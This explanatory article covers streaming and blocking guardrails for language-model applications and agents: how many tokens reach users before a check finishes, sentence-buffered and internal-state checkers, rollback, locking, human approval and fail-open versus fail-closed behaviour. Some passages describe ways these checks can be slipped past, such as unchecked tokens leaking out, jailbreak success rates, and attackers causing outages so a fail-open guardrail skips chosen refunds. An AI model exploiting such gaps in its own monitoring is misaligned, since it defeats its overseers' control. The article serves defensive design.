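In the Guardrails library, one setting turns on streaming, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may then appear briefly. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* says that, by default, a block ends the stream with an error message, but the user keeps everything streamed before the block.

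Larger pieces require fewer checks but make the wait for each piece longer. The guardrail for Bedrock's agents runs every 50 characters by default (AWS, *StreamingConfigurations*, 2026). Small pieces can split a dangerous phrase in two, so NVIDIA's software repeats the end of each piece at the start of the next check.

### How much text gets ahead of the check

The amount of unchecked text depends on how fast the guardrail is compared with the model. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, express this as a ratio:

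ρ = r / g

Here r is the time the guardrail needs for a decision and g is the time the model needs to generate a token. If the application shows tokens immediately, the number of further tokens that reach the user during a check is about

max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

with ρ rounded up. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token in their tests. With a 30-millisecond check, ρ is about 3.06, so three more tokens get through. A smoother version of the formula, ρ − 1, gives about two. The 70-billion-parameter model took 99.2 milliseconds per token, so the same check would finish before the next token appeared.

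Their own guardrails took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, which keeps ρ below 1 for both models. The tightest pairing had a ρ of 0.969, so a guardrail slowdown of about 4% would let a token through. A faster model would have the same effect, and at 320 tokens a second, the 30-millisecond check would let nine tokens through.

The formula assumes that the guardrail always works on the newest text. If it instead checks every token in turn and ρ is 3.06, it keeps falling behind. By the time it has checked 100 tokens, the model has generated about 306, and 206 unchecked tokens are on the screen. A guardrail that skips ahead to the newest text after each check avoids this backlog, but a token that appears just after a check begins still has to wait for that check to end and then for its own. This can take almost 60 milliseconds, in which time the model generates about six more tokens.

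A few extra tokens may be harmless in an essay. If the answer contains a password, they may be the part that matters.

### Tokens, sentences or whole answers

The choice depends on both speed and how much text a guardrail needs to make a judgment. Kavumba and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of text needed by training their guardrail, StreamGuard, to predict where an answer is heading. For each partial answer in the training data, they had four models write four continuations each. A separate safety model scored the 16 results for harm, and the average became the training target. The start of bomb-making instructions therefore gets a high score before any dangerous detail appears.

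The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers by the end of the unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an earlier token-level guardrail of similar size, flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. In a separate test on harmless answers that use alarming words, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5%.

Checking the whole answer still improves accuracy slightly. On six standard sets of answers, StreamGuard had an average F1 score of 81.9, while the best whole-answer guardrails in the comparison scored 83.6. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100 is perfect. The gap is small, but whole-answer guardrails produce a result only after the answer is complete, which is too late to keep an unsafe answer from the user unless the application has withheld it until then.

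Checking more often also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check independently had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 16 checks would interrupt about 8% of harmless answers and 160 checks would interrupt 55%. Consecutive checks read almost the same text, so their errors aren't independent and the real increase is smaller. Kavumba and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring two unsafe results in a row.

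Checking one sentence at a time is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects tokens in a hidden buffer until a sentence is complete, checks the answer so far, and shows the sentence only if it passes. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly interrupted 7.41% of safe ones. The same averages for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, calculated from the paper's results, are 69.6% and 9.3%. The researchers built one of the five sets in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without that set, SentGuard still detects more unsafe answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream, 90.7% compared with 77.8%.

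The buffer adds little delay because the model writes the next sentence while SentGuard checks the current one. Yu and colleagues estimated this by replaying recorded answers, with an average of 160 tokens in 16 pieces and 36 milliseconds per check. At 40 tokens a second, their figures imply these times:

| Method | First text appears after | Added to the total time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer, then check it | 4.04 seconds | 36 ms |
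| Stop the model during each check | 0.29 seconds | 576 ms |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | 0.29 seconds | 36 ms |

The overlap works as long as a piece takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, ten tokens take 31 milliseconds to write, so the model waits briefly for each check. This raises the total delay to 102.5 milliseconds. These estimates leave out the queues and network delays of a live service.

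A guardrail can also read the model's internal numbers instead of running a separate model on the text. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a guardrail of this kind that adds only 0.82% to 2.26% to the response time of a model with 122 billion parameters. Its best version had an F1 score of 86.0 on unsafe answers, close to the 86.6 of a version of Qwen3Guard that reads the whole answer. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. Because one GPU serves many requests in a batch, software that makes the GPU wait for a safety score at the wrong moment stalls the whole batch, and the delay can far exceed the time the check itself takes.

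*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast check with a slow one. When the fast check, a token-level guardrail, raises an alarm, the slow check predicts the rest of the answer, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if the slow check agrees. This reduced wrongful blocking from 28.7% to 7.2% on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, while the success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. But the model keeps generating during the slow check, so an application that keeps displaying text would show the reader the passage that raised the alarm. When the alarm is raised, the application should hold back the text until the slow check gives its verdict.

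### Working ahead while holding back effects

SentGuard's buffer is a form of speculative execution. The system keeps working on the assumption that the check will pass, but nothing it does becomes visible outside until the check finishes. If the check fails, the system discards the work, which is called a rollback. For SentGuard, that means discarding a hidden sentence, which wastes some computing time.

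If a check takes c seconds and the next step takes b seconds, waiting takes c + b seconds and working ahead takes the longer of the two, so working ahead saves min(b, c) seconds. Suppose the guardrail needs two seconds to approve a refund and the model needs three to write the confirmation email. If the model writes during the check, the customer waits three seconds instead of five. If the guardrail blocks the refund, the system discards two seconds of writing, but the customer learns of the block as soon as they would have if the model had waited.

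The email has to stay in the outbox until verification passes, and everything that depends on the email has to wait too. If a second agent reads the draft and records the refund in the shop's accounts, a rollback must also undo that record. The simplest way to keep track of dependent work is to do all speculative work in a private copy of the data that other programs cannot read.

A rollback can fully undo only what has stayed inside the system:

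| The system can discard | The system cannot take back |
|---|---|
| A draft that nobody has seen | Text that a user has read |
| Changes in an open database transaction | A payment that another bank has received |
| Files in a private working copy | A parcel that has left the warehouse |
| A calculation | Personal data in a request to an outside service |

A bank may return a payment, but the refund is a new transaction that compensates for the old one, and the recipient may already have spent the money. Ferrando likewise distinguishes preventing an effect from compensating for it later. Reads that seem harmless can also have effects. A web search sends the search terms to another company, and opening a one-time link uses it up. An agent that works ahead of verification should therefore hold back some reads as well.

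Working ahead doesn't solve the continuity problem either. While the guardrail checks the refund, the model may write an email promising $80, and a colleague may reduce the refund to $30. The speculative work has its own check-use window, which opens when the model reads the order, so the system has to compare the versions again before releasing the email, as it would for the payment.

### Delay, queues and deadlock

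Locking the record until the check finishes stops other programs from changing it in the meantime, but they then have to wait too. Suppose the shop locks its daily refund budget while a two-second guardrail checks each refund. It can then pay at most 30 refunds a minute, however many servers it has.

Queues form well before that limit. Let s be the time each refund holds the lock and u the share of the time that the lock is in use. If requests arrive at random and s is always the same, the average wait for the lock is

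us / (2(1 − u))

At 15 requests a minute, u is 0.5 and the average wait is one second. At 27 a minute, u is 0.9 and the average wait is nine seconds, more than four times as long as the check. The shop can avoid most of this waiting by running the guardrail before it takes the lock, then holding the lock only while it confirms that nothing relevant has changed and pays.

Locks can also stop work altogether. If a refund agent locks order 1182 and then needs the budget, while an accounting agent has locked the budget and needs order 1182, each waits for the other forever, which is called a deadlock. Programmers prevent deadlocks by having every program take locks in the same sequence, for example by always locking the budget before any order.

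Guardrails can cause a less obvious deadlock, in which the payment tool locks the order and waits for a verdict while the guardrail waits to read that order. The tool can avoid this by passing the locked version of the order to the guardrail with the request. A time limit on locks also ends a deadlock, but it brings back the danger that a program pauses, loses its lock and then writes anyway.

### When the checker fails

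When a guardrail is blocking, no payment can go through while it is down. A guardrail that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If every payment must pass three such guardrails, and they fail independently, payments are blocked for more than two hours a month.

During those minutes, the system can fail closed and stop payments, or fail open and let them through unchecked. A shop that pays 10,000 refunds a day would handle about 300 in 43 minutes. If the guardrail normally blocks 2% of requests, failing open would let through about six bad refunds, while failing closed would delay nearly 300 good ones. If the refunds are small, the shop might reasonably choose to fail open.

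That calculation assumes outages happen by chance. An attacker may be able to cause one, for instance by flooding the guardrail with requests or sending a message so long that the check times out. If the system fails open, the attacker can then choose which refunds go unchecked.

Failing open can also hide a permanent fault. If a guardrail in OpenAI's Guardrails library cannot run, for example because a developer misspelled its model's name, the program by default continues and records that the guardrail did not trigger, as it would for a harmless request. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although security engineers would call it failing open. An optional strict mode raises an error instead. In its newer advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

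Whatever the shop chooses, it should record a missing verdict as missing, not as a pass. Ferrando's software applies a similar rule to monitors. If a monitor misses an event, the software marks the monitor as out of sync, so the gate doesn't rely on the monitor's outdated information about the system without anyone knowing.

The choice can differ by action. If the guardrail fails, the shop's assistant could still tell customers where their parcels are, queue large refunds, and approve refunds under $20 with a fixed rule that needs no model. Engineers should test that rule in advance, since it will be the only protection during an outage.

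### Holding resources during human review

Human approval is the slowest blocking check. The Agents SDK can pause a run before a sensitive tool call, save its state and resume it after someone approves the call, even much later. In OpenAI's example, a support agent asks to cancel order 123. If the warehouse ships that order overnight, the approval still lets the saved run continue in the morning. None of the four steps OpenAI describes for pausing and resuming rechecks the order, so the developer has to build that check into the tool.

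Locking the order overnight would hold up everyone else's work on it, and locking the whole refund budget would be worse. If the budget is $5,000 and the manager has to review a request for $800, the shop can instead reserve $800 and leave $4,200 for other customers. The reservation needs clear rules:

1. The system checks the remaining budget and sets the amount aside in one atomic step.
2. If the manager approves, the payment uses up the reservation.
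3. If the manager refuses, the money returns to the budget.
4. If the reservation expires, the request for approval expires with it.

Without the last rule, the manager could approve a refund after the shop has spent the money on someone else.

If six requests for $800 each were waiting, their reservations would tie up $4,800, and the shop would have to turn away ordinary refunds even if the manager later refused all six. The shop can limit this by capping the share of the budget that waiting requests may hold, or by having the manager review them more often. A reservation also protects only the specific thing reserved. Setting $800 aside doesn't stop a missing parcel from turning up, so the payment tool still has to check the order again after the approval.

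For order 1182, the system should reserve the right to issue a refund. When the assistant proposes a refund, the database can mark the order "refund pending" in an atomic step that succeeds only if the order has not been refunded or already marked. Colleagues can still correct the address or add notes. An employee who takes the customer's call at 10:00:05 would then see that a refund is pending, provided the telephone desk's software checks for the mark before it pays.
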